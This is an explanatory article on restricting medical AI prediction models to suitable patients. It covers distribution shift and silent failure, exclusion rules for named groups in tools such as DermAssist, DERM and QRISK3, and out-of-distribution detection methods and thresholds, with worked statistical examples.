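# Restricting medical AI to the patients it works for: patient groups, out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty thresholds

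## Why a medical AI can be safe for some patients and not for others

Selective deployment means using a medical AI system for some patients and withholding it from those for whom its developers or users expect it to perform poorly or unpredictably. Most of these systems are prediction models, which take in a mammogram, a photograph of a mole or a set of blood results and return a number, such as the chance that the patient has cancer now or will die within ten years. The same model can be accurate for one group of patients and badly wrong for another, and the number looks the same in both cases. When a hospital does not use the model for a patient, the patient sees a clinician or has another test instead. This is called deferral.

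### From past patients to a yes or no

Developers build a clinical model from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs come close to those outcomes. This process can use any pattern in the records that helps, whether it reflects the disease or only the way a hospital happened to collect its data. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) note in *Generalization* that deep neural networks are prone to picking up such accidental patterns, and that medical datasets make the problem worse because they are often small, noisy and full of gaps.

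The finished model gives each patient a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score calls for action. That cut-off is the threshold. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI on past images from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. Of these women, 2,001 had a cancer that came to light at that screening visit or in the 39 months after it. At the thresholds the researchers chose, the published rates work out to roughly these counts:

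| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the woman for recall | 1,082 | 6,496 | 7,578 |
| AI does not flag her | 919 | 107,476 | 108,395 |
| Total | 2,001 | 113,972 | 115,973 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 1,082 of 2,001, or 54%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 94%. Sensitivity looks low partly because the 2,001 include women whose cancers nobody found until years later. The first human reader caught 44% of the same 2,001 cancers, and the AI flagged 91% of those found in the original screening round. The top row shows that about one in seven flagged women had cancer.

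Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which medical statisticians also call the c-statistic). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new machine raised every woman's score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, while the number of women over the threshold might double. The AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes. A model can rank patients well and still overestimate every patient's risk by a factor of two.

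### What "validated" covers

Before a model goes into use, researchers normally test it on patients whose records were not used in training. If it does well, they tend to call it validated. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a 2024 methods guide, warns that readers can mistake the word for a sign of approval for clinical use. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a good test result describes one population in one setting in one period, because patients differ between hospitals, measurements differ between machines and clinicians, and both change over time.

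Researchers tested a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the expected range for a new group was 0.63 (not much use) to 0.87 (very good). A hip-fracture model is more worrying because an ordinary test didn't reveal its problem. It had an AUROC of 0.78 on held-back X-rays from the same hospitals. This fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients who were alike in age, sex, weight, recent falls and pain. It fell to 0.52, close to guessing, when the patients were also alike in scanner type and in how urgently a doctor had ordered the X-ray. Most of the model's apparent accuracy had come from who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them, so a hospital with different scanners and ordering habits would have had little reason to trust it.

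Van Calster and colleagues argue that even good results from dozens of sites cannot guarantee that a model will perform well at the next one. That is true, though no medical test could offer that guarantee either. Their practical advice is milder. They recommend checking the model locally before use and continuing to check it afterwards. Selective deployment therefore always relies on an estimate, based on past data, of which patients the model works for, and that estimate can go out of date.

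### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics*, a 2025 review, gives the usual division into three types: a change in the mix of inputs *x*, written P(*x*); a change in the frequency of the outcome *y*, written P(*y*); and a change in the link between them, written P(*y*|*x*), so that the same inputs now mean a different risk.

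A new scanner changes the images an AI receives and can change how often it flags patients. In the UK mammography study, Google's AI flagged 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model from the same manufacturer. Kelly and colleagues then ran the system in the background at two London services in the winter of 2023–24, with thresholds based on images from around 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team reset the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUROC, measured breast by breast, was 0.98 in both the old data and the new, so the model was still ranking women well but its threshold was wrong. New machines were probably only part of the cause, since the researchers also point to changes in the readers' behaviour and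 in the mix of cases.

Disease frequency changes when a model moves from a referral clinic, where many patients have the condition, to a screening clinic, where few do. Suppose sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* stay fixed and the disease has frequency *p*. Then

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

and a small *p* drags the whole fraction down. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, report a competition to detect early cancerous change in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet's lining that calls for regular check-ups. The best entry had an AUROC of 0.92. With its threshold set to catch 90% of the abnormal images, 32% of its alarms were correct in the full test set, where about one image in eight was abnormal. At one abnormal image per hundred normal ones, the organisers'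 estimate for routine check-ups, 3.5% were correct. The formula gives nearly the same drop if specificity stays at about 73% throughout, so nothing about the model needs to get worse for its alarms to become mostly noise.

A model's sensitivity and specificity can change from one group of patients to another, although *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) simplifies by treating them as fixed. When the frequency of a disease changes, the kind of patient who has it often changes too. In an ovarian tumour study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres, and the models ranked patients somewhat less well at the other centres.

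A new treatment changes the link between a model's inputs and the outcome. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a November 2026 paper on bedside monitoring, describes a hypothetical hospital that steps in earlier and more aggressively than the one whose records trained the model. Fewer of its patients deteriorate from the same physiological state, so the model overestimates their risk. The same probably happened over time in heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe a British and Irish study of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart operations. In 2001, when the study began, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The study's researchers pointed to better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare, which they thought might have made surgeons more willing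 to operate. The inputs had also shifted, since patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of treatment.

Such mixtures are normal, and they matter because the options for correction depend on the kind of change. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) draws finer distinctions, separating changes in the patients, in the equipment, in how a disease shows itself in the body, and in how experts label the images. There is a standard correction for a known change in how common a disease is, but correcting for a change in how it shows itself requires strong assumptions about the form of that change.

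### Silent failure

A wrong output does limited harm if the system flags it as doubtful, because a clinician can check it. Silent failures, which are wrong outputs that the system does not flag, are more dangerous. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) defines them slightly more narrowly, as wrong predictions with high confidence scores, and links them mainly to distribution shift. Even a perfectly calibrated model can fail silently. Among patients whose predictions it gives a probability of 95%, about one in twenty still gets a wrong result, and nothing in the output distinguishes that result from the correct ones.

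Whole hospital systems can miss a failure in the same way. By 2011 EuroSCORE was predicting well over twice as many deaths as occurred, yet its AUROC had shown no steady decline over the decade, so anyone watching only the AUROC would have missed the error. *Validation is not enough*, a July 2026 study of clinical AI after deployment, found the same pattern and adds that it lasts because the outcomes needed to expose an error arrive late. The delay was 3 to 14 days for the sepsis model in that study, and it can be years for a cancer that a screening round misses.

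The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score that ranks more than five million patients a year by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days, and it treats the top tenth as high-risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of these high-risk flags that proved correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the first and last years of the data, and false positives rose by about 18,300. Much of this change was inevitable, because the score always flags a tenth of patients and the share of all patients who were admitted or died had fallen from 3.8% to 3.0%. No individual veteran's record would have shown the change. Not all hospitals monitor their AI for problems. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, an October 2026 review, cites a national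 sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after installing it in 2024.

### Wait, release, or select

In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) describe three options for a developer whose model works well for most patients but poorly or unpredictably for some. Delayed deployment withholds the model until it works well for every group, so patients it could already help have to wait. Expedited deployment releases it to everyone once it works for most, which exposes the remaining patients to its errors. Selective deployment releases it only for the patients it works well for. The others avoid its errors but go without its benefits, either for a time or, if their condition is rare enough, perhaps permanently.

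The two ethicists favour selection in some circumstances. Their examples are breast cancer in men and melanoma in dark-skinned patients, which are both so rare that there is little training data. But if a less accurate tool would still do a group more good than harm, they would offer it to that group and be honest about how accurate it is for them.

Selection needs a selection rule, something that settles for each patient whether to use the model's output. Vandersluis and Savulescu name three:

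- manual patient segmentation, in which people write the rule in terms of recorded traits such as sex, age or skin type
- out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, programs that score how unlike the training data a new patient's data are
- uncertainty estimates, numbers attached to single predictions that are meant to show how likely each is to be wrong

Vandersluis and Savulescu doubt that patient groups, out-of-distribution detection or uncertainty thresholds are robust ways to decide which patients to exclude. The patients at risk may not fall into familiar groups, and the technical work they cite casts doubt on the reliability of the two automatic methods. Where there is no workable way to exclude patients, they would delay deployment. Goetz and colleagues, including Vandersluis, add that an automatic selection method can fail on the same unfamiliar patients that the model fails on.

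This leads to four positions. The first is to exclude named groups in advance, which lets everybody inspect and debate the rule but depends on whether recorded traits identify the patients on whom models fail. The second is to screen each patient's data with a detector. This needs no list of groups, but it assumes that the inputs that look unfamiliar are the ones that cause errors. The third is to let the model abstain from answering when its uncertainty is too high, which requires uncertainty estimates that stay reliable after the scanners, patients or treatments change. The fourth position opposes the other three and holds that no patients should be left out, because exclusion may fall on people whom medicine already serves badly and may reduce the pressure to build something that works for them. Much of that dispute depends on whether patients whose cases go back to a clinician do better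 than they would have done with the AI.

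## The case for excluding named patient groups

Patient segmentation, the oldest way to restrict a clinical model, means writing down in advance who the model is for. Because the rule exists before anyone uses the model, a doctor, a regulator or a patients' group can read it, object to it and later check from the records whether staff followed it. A hospital can count how many of its patients the rule would exclude before buying the model. Staff can also give an excluded patient an honest reason in one sentence, for instance that nobody has tested the model on men.

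The rule also needs no extra software, which could fail when a hospital changes its scanners. An age limit works the same way with any scanner, though it helps only if the patients it excludes are the ones on whom the model fails.

### Breast cancer in men, melanoma in dark skin

Vandersluis and Savulescu defend selective deployment with two cases. The easier one is *Adjutorium*, a prognosis model from the van der Schaar Lab at the University of Cambridge. It predicts how long a patient with early breast cancer is likely to survive under different treatments after breast-conserving surgery. The lab trained and tested it on registry data from nearly a million women in the UK and the US, and offers it for women only. Men get breast cancer too, about one for every hundred women, and they are 35% more likely to die of it. But their hormones differ, the disease presents somewhat differently in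 them, and clinical trials include very few of them, so developers cannot simply apply to men what they learn from women.

Vandersluis and Savulescu think the Cambridge team was right to leave men out. Women with a deadly disease could benefit at once, and men were no worse off than before the model existed. If the team had extended the model to men using a few male records, it might have led to the wrong treatments for them and become less accurate for women as well. Withholding the model from everyone would have denied many women its benefits without helping men.

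This is hard to argue with, although nobody showed that the model fails for men. The researchers left men out because they had too little data to build or test a model for them. That is common in this field. *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*, a 2025 test of another breast cancer tool, used the records of 101,282 Dutch patients, all women.

The second case is DermAssist, a Google phone app that suggested what a skin problem might be. According to Vandersluis and Savulescu, Google released it in Europe in 2021 to patients of all skin tones. Liu, Jain and colleagues trained the underlying model to recognise 26 common conditions from photographs and a short medical history (*A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, 2019). On 963 test cases, the model's first choice matched the diagnosis of a panel of dermatologists 67% of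 the time, compared with 63% for other dermatologists and 45% for primary care doctors.

Those averages come from very few patients with dark skin. Dermatologists sort skin into six Fitzpatrick types, from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Vandersluis and Savulescu count 46 type VI samples among 16,530 used for training and 1 among 4,146 used for validation. The 2019 preprint gives slightly lower counts, after the researchers had removed cases that showed several conditions or that dermatologists could not diagnose:

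| Fitzpatrick type | Development cases | Validation cases |
|---|---|---|
| I | 36 | 9 |
| II | 2,419 | 383 |
| III | 5,768 | 2,412 |
| IV | 4,457 | 724 |
| V | 456 | 101 |
| VI | 41 | 1 |
| Unknown | 844 | 126 |
| Total | 14,021 | 3,756 |

The model's accuracy for type VI can only be 0% or 100%, because the validation set has just one type VI patient. Liu and colleagues therefore discuss accuracy only for types II to IV, where the model's first choice was right 69% to 72% of the time. The table also lists fewer development cases for type I, the palest skin, than for type VI, the darkest, so anyone who excluded groups by sample count alone would have to exclude type I as well.

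Google responded to its critics in 2021 in Vice's *Google’s New Dermatology App Wasn’t Designed for People With Darker Skin*. A spokesman said the company had since added millions more images and data donated by thousands of people. Google also showed the reporter slides that put the system's accuracy for Black patients at 87.9%, the highest of any ethnic group. But the slides grouped patients by ethnicity rather than skin type, and the study behind them included nobody with type VI skin, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the system works for the patients the critics were worried about. Google now describes DermAssist as no longer in development.

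Vandersluis and Savulescu did not know whether the app had harmed anyone, since Google had published no real-world results and nobody had run a prospective trial. If the app did dark-skinned users more harm than good, for example by missing melanomas, they saw a strong argument for offering it only to light-skinned users while Google urgently gathered more data. If its main fault was extra false alarms, and these led more dark-skinned patients to see a specialist and get effective treatment, they thought everybody should have it.

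### When exclusion is acceptable

The ethicists Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that the case for excluding a group is stronger when exclusion does not leave its members worse off, when clinicians can care for them properly without the model, and when nobody can collect the missing data in the short or medium term. The case is weaker when these conditions are not met, especially for groups with a history of discrimination. They say developers must treat the exclusion as temporary and tell excluded patients why the model is not for them and when that should change. They also want these patients to have easier and cheaper access to clinicians.

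They also see a commercial danger. A company that is allowed to sell a version for the majority has less reason to build one for anyone else, so they want regulators to check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the company keeps to its plan for ending it.

The condition about missing data is hard to apply to DermAssist. Vandersluis and Savulescu point out that a company worth $1.5 trillion could presumably pay for representative samples, and they defend selection there only by assuming, for argument's sake, that money could not solve the problem quickly. They also limit their argument to diseases that are rare in the excluded group, which leaves out diabetes and heart disease, where there are plenty of patients to learn from. These limits make their position narrower than a general licence to exclude, and easier to defend against the ethical objections to leaving patients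 out.

### Exclusions already in use

Doctors have worked with exclusions of this sort for years. British GPs use a calculator called QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, recommends it for people aged 25 to 84 without the disease. NICE tells doctors not to use any such tool for people already at high risk, including those with type 1 diabetes, signs of kidney disease, or familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited condition that causes very high cholesterol.

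These patients are excluded partly because they need attention whatever the calculator shows, so a low score could only mislead. NICE also kept the exclusions for type 1 diabetes and kidney disease because nobody had validated QRISK3 for these patients in a population separate from the one its developers used. Exclusion does the patients very little harm here. Doctors offer statins, which lower cholesterol, to other people with a score of 10% or more, but NICE recommends offering them to anyone with type 1 diabetes who is over 40, with no score needed. Someone excluded from a skin app is much worse off, because they have to find a dermatologist instead.

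NICE sometimes recommends a tool for a group even when it expects errors. In the records used to develop QRISK3, many people with moderate depression were classed as having severe mental illness, so the calculator may underestimate the risk for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. NICE still recommends it for them and asks doctors to use judgement when interpreting the result. That seems reasonable, since the previous version did not account for severe mental illness, but unlike a strict exclusion, it depends on the GP remembering the warning.

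Makers of medical devices write the rule into the label. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) names the patients as adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, the manufacturer's own statement, sets the minimum age at 22 and excludes several further groups:

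- people who are pregnant
- people with blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses cannot correct
- people who have had retinal surgery, laser treatment of the retina or injections into the eye
- people for whom eye photography is unsafe, for instance because a medicine has made them sensitive to light

Some patient groups can be excluded without showing that the AI would be wrong about them. Someone with blurred vision, for example, should see an eye doctor whatever the software finds.

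The label also restricts the equipment. Digital Diagnostics permits only one camera, the Topcon NW400. The FDA's *Indications for Use* form for EyeArt, a similar product, lists that camera and two Canon models. Limiting the cameras is a blunt but sensible way to handle the scanner problem.

### DERM and darker skin

The closest current parallel to DermAssist is DERM, software from Skin Analytics that assesses images of suspicious skin lesions. It can take a patient off the NHS's urgent cancer pathway without a clinician looking at the image. In May 2025 NICE allowed the NHS to use it for three years while the company gathers more evidence, and recommended that a health professional also review the lesions of people with black or brown skin. NICE left these recommendations unchanged when it last reviewed the guidance, in March 2026. The current version of NICE's *Evidence generation plan for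 artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) defines this group as people with Fitzpatrick skin types 5 and 6. DERM can still assess these patients, and the guidance excludes them only from being sent home without a health professional's review.

The overall evidence for DERM looks good. In Skin Analytics' data from NHS services, it caught 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas. But NICE reports that one of the main studies included nobody with black skin and that in another only 1% of patients had black skin. More recent company data on skin types 5 and 6 showed no missed cancers, but the committee judged that there was too little data to rely on. Skin Analytics replies in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that there is no evidence that DERM does worse on black or brown skin, only less data. Both sides are right about the evidence, but they disagree about what to do until there is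 more. The company adds that local services may decide for themselves how to apply the guidance, so some patients may not get the extra check.

The professional review gives patients with darker skin an extra safeguard but probably also more unnecessary appointments. NICE's external reviewers estimated that it could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. At two NHS trusts, however, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's decisions to discharge a patient. DERM detected between 96% and 100% of cancers at those trusts, so nearly all the patients whose discharge was overturned must have been free of cancer.

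A less noticed rule, based on where the lesion is, excludes far more people. DERM is unsuitable for lesions under hair, on mucous membranes, near nails, or on palms and soles, and in the company's NHS data about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible. Coverage, the share of patients for whom staff use the model's output, is therefore about three-quarters before anyone considers skin colour. NICE notes that lesions on palms and soles are more common in Black and Asian patients, who usually go straight to a dermatologist with them, so this rule also affects those patients more.

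### From a list of groups to a rule

A developer or hospital writing such a rule starts by listing candidate groups. Some come from medical knowledge, because a disease can look different in men or on dark skin. Others come from counting the training data, as in the table above, or from the equipment used. It is best to fix the list before looking at the results. Someone who compares twenty groups with the average, using a 95% standard, should expect about one to look unusual by luck even if the model works equally well for all.

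The next step is to estimate performance in each group, with an interval to show how far chance could have moved the figure. Suppose a test set includes 40 people from one group who have cancer, and the model finds 36 of them. Its observed sensitivity is 90%, but with a different 40 patients it might have found 33 or 39. If the model finds a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cancers, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

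$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 36 of 40 cancers, this gives an interval of about 77% to 96%. For 360 of 400, the observed sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval is about 87% to 93%. Ten times as many cancers only cut the interval to about a third of its width, because the width is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Even when a model finds all 10 cancers in a small group, the interval extends down to about 72%.

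Small groups are difficult to study because only patients who have the disease count towards $n$. NICE estimates that 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, so a study needs about 670 referred patients to collect 40 cancers and about 6,700 to collect 400. NICE also heard that fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. At that rate, collecting 40 cancers in these groups would take more than 130,000 urgent referrals from the general population. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that just over 650,000 people entered the urgent pathway in 2023/24, which suggests about 200 such cancers a year in England. Collecting 400 would take two years with every hospital taking part. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure for all UK skin cancers to one English pathway. It is probably also optimistic,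 because some of these cancers will be on palms and soles, where DERM cannot assess them.

The third step is to set a minimum standard. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 85%. The group with 400 cancers passes, because its whole interval lies above 85%. The group with 40 cancers has the same observed sensitivity, but its interval runs from 77% to 96%. The hospital will exclude this smaller group if it requires proof that the model meets the standard, but include it if it requires proof that the model falls short before excluding a group. For small groups, this choice about the burden of proof often matters more than the model's actual accuracy. In the examples above, the authorities mostly require proof that the model works, and they exclude or double-check patients for whom there is little evidence.

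The standard should also depend on what patients would get instead. In a real-world study that NICE considered, DERM on its own caught 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from images caught 97.0%, with overlapping intervals. Skin Analytics told the committee that health professionals are also less accurate on the skin of Black and Asian patients. If that is right, a model could fall short of an absolute target for these patients and still be more accurate than the clinicians who would assess them instead. A hospital that sets a minimum standard for the model without measuring its own clinicians on the same group may therefore send those patients for a less accurate assessment.

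Staff must also be able to apply the exclusion criterion, and skin type can be hard to determine. Liu and colleagues had three trained raters judge skin type from the photographs in each case and took the majority view, but it remained unknown in 6.0% of development cases and 3.4% of validation cases. A rule based on skin type needs an instruction for such patients, and the cautious choice is to exclude them.

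Where to draw the boundary is also a judgement. NICE says the evidence for DERM comes mainly from skin types 1 to 3, while the recommended second read covers types 5 and 6. For people with type 4 skin, there is little evidence for the tool and no specific recommendation of a second read. The FDA (2024) drew the line differently for DermaSensor, a device that helps clinicians judge possible skin cancers, grouping types IV to VI together as patients for whom less data exists.

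The last step is to decide where excluded patients go. Digital Diagnostics tells clinics to retest a patient at once, or refer them to an eye-care provider, if LumineticsCore gives no result. It warns that the failure may itself be a sign of disease, such as a cataract or serious retinopathy. While some patients are excluded from DERM, NICE also wants Skin Analytics to ensure that data are collected on patients' skin types, DERM's accuracy, its disagreements with current practice and the lesions it could not assess. The company must submit this evidence after three years, and NICE will not fully recommend DERM without better data on skin types 5 and 6. This comes close to the temporary, closely supervised exclusion that Vandersluis and Savulescu ask for.

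### What makers must disclose

Device law in both the US and the EU requires makers to state who a product is for, but has weaker requirements on accuracy in each group. In the US, a prescription device's labelling must give its indications, contraindications and precautions. How much subgroup information a label includes depends largely on the FDA's review of that product. The FDA text on DermaSensor gives a fair amount of detail about the device's limits. It notes the thinner data on darker skin and lists places where nobody has tested the device, including scars, tattoos, palms, soles and the skin under nails.

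In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires instructions for use to specify the indications, the contraindications and the intended patients. For high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, the AI Act also requires the instructions to give, where appropriate, the system's performance for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. This requirement does not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Until then, a European hospital may have to ask the manufacturer how well a device works on type VI skin.

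## The case for screening out unfamiliar patient data

A written list of exclusions covers only the patients its writers thought of. Goetz and colleagues argue that the patients on whom a model fails often share a combination of traits and may not fall into groups by sex, age or ethnicity. A mammography model might be reliable for older women and for women with breast implants, but not for older women with implants at a hospital that has just changed its scanner. Nobody would think to list that group as an exclusion, and few studies would include enough of these women to test the model on them.

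Alternatively, a hospital can select patients one at a time, using an out-of-distribution detector that compares each patient's data with the model's training data. This doesn't require recording anyone's skin type.

A detector can also catch errors unrelated to who the patient is. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) describes hospital image archives that send scans of other body parts to software built for lungs. According to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), diagnostic software without a detector may still produce a probability for an image irrelevant to its task.

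Goetz and colleagues add that researchers already exclude patients like this informally. For instance, they throw out records with "too many" missing values, and the cut-off varies greatly between studies. A detector would at least apply one stated rule to everyone. For medium-risk and high-risk uses, Goetz and colleagues want a person involved alongside a detector whenever the result directly affects a patient, and they want excluded patients to see an expert clinician so that their care is equally good.

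A detector can react only to what is in the data. Suppose a hospital gave the women-only breast cancer model from Cambridge the record of a man whose age and tumour were typical of the women the model was trained on. Unless the record included his sex, the detector would find nothing unusual. This is a good reason to use a detector in addition to a label.

### Distance from the training data

Every detector reduces a patient's data to a single score and compares it with a threshold. The score can measure how far the patient is from the patients in the training data. A program can calculate this distance directly from blood results. For images, developers usually calculate it from the numbers in the model's second-to-last layer, just before the layer that chooses between diagnoses, because these numbers summarise the features the model has extracted from the image. This list of numbers is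 the feature vector, written *z*.

Ordinary distance ignores the fact that measurements vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the training data and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how closely the measurements vary together.

Take haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of the blood that consists of red cells), which normally rise and fall together. Put both on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and suppose their correlation is 0.8. For a patient with values *a* and *b*, the formula becomes

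$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 1.6\,ab}{0.36}$$

A patient with high haemoglobin and high haematocrit, at (2, 2), has a squared distance of 1.6/0.36, or 4.4. A patient with high haemoglobin and low haematocrit, at (2, −2), has a squared distance of 14.4/0.36, or 40. If the training data follow a bell-shaped distribution, 95% of patients have a squared distance below 5.99, so the detector accepts the first patient and flags the second. The two are equally far from the average by ordinary distance. Each of the second patient's results is unremarkable alone, since about one person in 22 is at least two standard deviations from the average on any given test, but a doctor who saw them together would probably suspect a laboratory error.

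*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied this method to neural networks. It fits a separate bell curve to the feature vectors of each class, such as each diagnosis, and scores a new input by its distance to the closest class average:

$$D^2(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

Each class has its own average, but all the classes share one covariance matrix. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that this is because there are usually too few examples to estimate a separate matrix for each class.

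The bell shape is an assumption, but it has some support. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that assigning each image to the class with the closest average worked about as well as using the network's normal output, or better. That would be surprising if bell curves described the features poorly.

Nearest-neighbour detectors don't need the assumption. They measure the distance from the new patient to the *k*-th closest patient in the training data:

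$$D_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

A patient with a rare disease can be far from every average and still pass if the training data include at least *k* similar patients. But the hospital needs a copy of the training data or the feature vectors. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) points out that privacy rules, commercial secrecy and the size of the data often make this impossible.

### Density and reconstruction

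Density models estimate how probable an input is, given the training data. Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, built one to protect software that outlines bleeding in CT scans of the head. One network compresses each three-dimensional scan into a sequence of 1,573 codes, each drawn from a fixed set of 256. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to predict each code from the codes before it. The probability of the whole scan is the product of these predictions:

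$$p(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

The score is the logarithm of this number, and a low value means an unfamiliar scan.

The team trained the detector on 687 head scans, all showing bleeding, so "familiar" meant similar to these scans rather than healthy. They tested it on 47 head scans from another source, 705 deliberately damaged copies of these, and scans from ten datasets of other organs or other types of imaging. The AUROC, which measures how well the detector's scores separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, was 1.00 for all ten datasets and for head scans with the skull removed or the brightness drastically reduced.

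The detector did much worse with two subtler changes. Its AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing, for scans with small amounts of random noise, and 0.55 for scans flipped from left to right. Graham and colleagues aren't very worried about this, because the bleeding software tended to make fewer false detections on such scans. That is reasonable for the noisy scans but not for the flipped ones, because the software could outline a bleed perfectly and still place it on the wrong side of the head.

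They also found that most scans on which the software marked many false bleeds had a low probability, so a probability threshold would have removed them. A hospital would want a detector to do this, at least for errors of this kind.

Reconstruction is a simpler method. A network learns to compress familiar scans and rebuild them, and the score is the difference between the original *x* and the rebuilt version $\hat{x}$:

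$$e(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

In the same study, reconstruction error didn't reliably identify unfamiliar scans. A network trained only on head scans should be bad at reconstructing livers, but for some kinds of unfamiliar scan the error was much smaller than for ordinary head scans. Correcting for how dark the images were helped with other organs but not with damaged head scans.

### Scores from the classifier's own outputs

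The cheapest detectors use numbers that the diagnostic model produces anyway. Before it gives probabilities, a classifier computes a raw score $f_c$ for each possible diagnosis *c*, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The maximum softmax detector takes the largest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliar data. The energy detector uses the logits themselves:

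$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c}$$

Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy.

Suppose a model choosing between two diagnoses gives one patient logits of 10 and 6 and another patient logits of 2 and −2. Softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 4 in both cases, so both patients get a top probability of 98.2%. The energies are about −10 and −2. If logits near 10 are normal for this model, the energy detector can flag the second patient, while the softmax detector treats the two alike.

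These methods need no second model and no copy of the training data, but they depend entirely on the network whose mistakes they are meant to catch. An input that causes an error in the network can therefore cause one in the detector too. Softmax also serves as an uncertainty estimate, and developers often start with it when they want a model to abstain on uncertain cases.

### Setting the threshold

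Developers can't collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input, so they usually set the threshold using familiar ones. They run the detector on held-back data of the same kind as the training data and choose the threshold $\tau$ that lets 95% of it through. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, describe this as standard practice. When a higher score *s* means more familiar data, the rule is

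$$\text{use the model if } s(x) \ge \tau, \qquad \text{defer if } s(x) < \tau$$

Researchers conventionally set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar patients, so any detector, however good, will reject about one in twenty of them. They then report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through at that threshold, where lower is better.

If 20 of every 1,000 scans at a hospital are unfamiliar and the detector has an FPR95 of 60%, it flags 8 of the 20 unfamiliar scans and 49 of the 980 familiar ones. Clinicians then review 57 scans, 49 of them unnecessarily, and the other 12 unfamiliar scans still go to the model. With an FPR95 of 5%, the detector would catch 19 of the 20 unfamiliar scans but still flag 49 familiar ones. The hospital can reduce unnecessary reviews by moving the threshold, but more unfamiliar scans would then reach the model.

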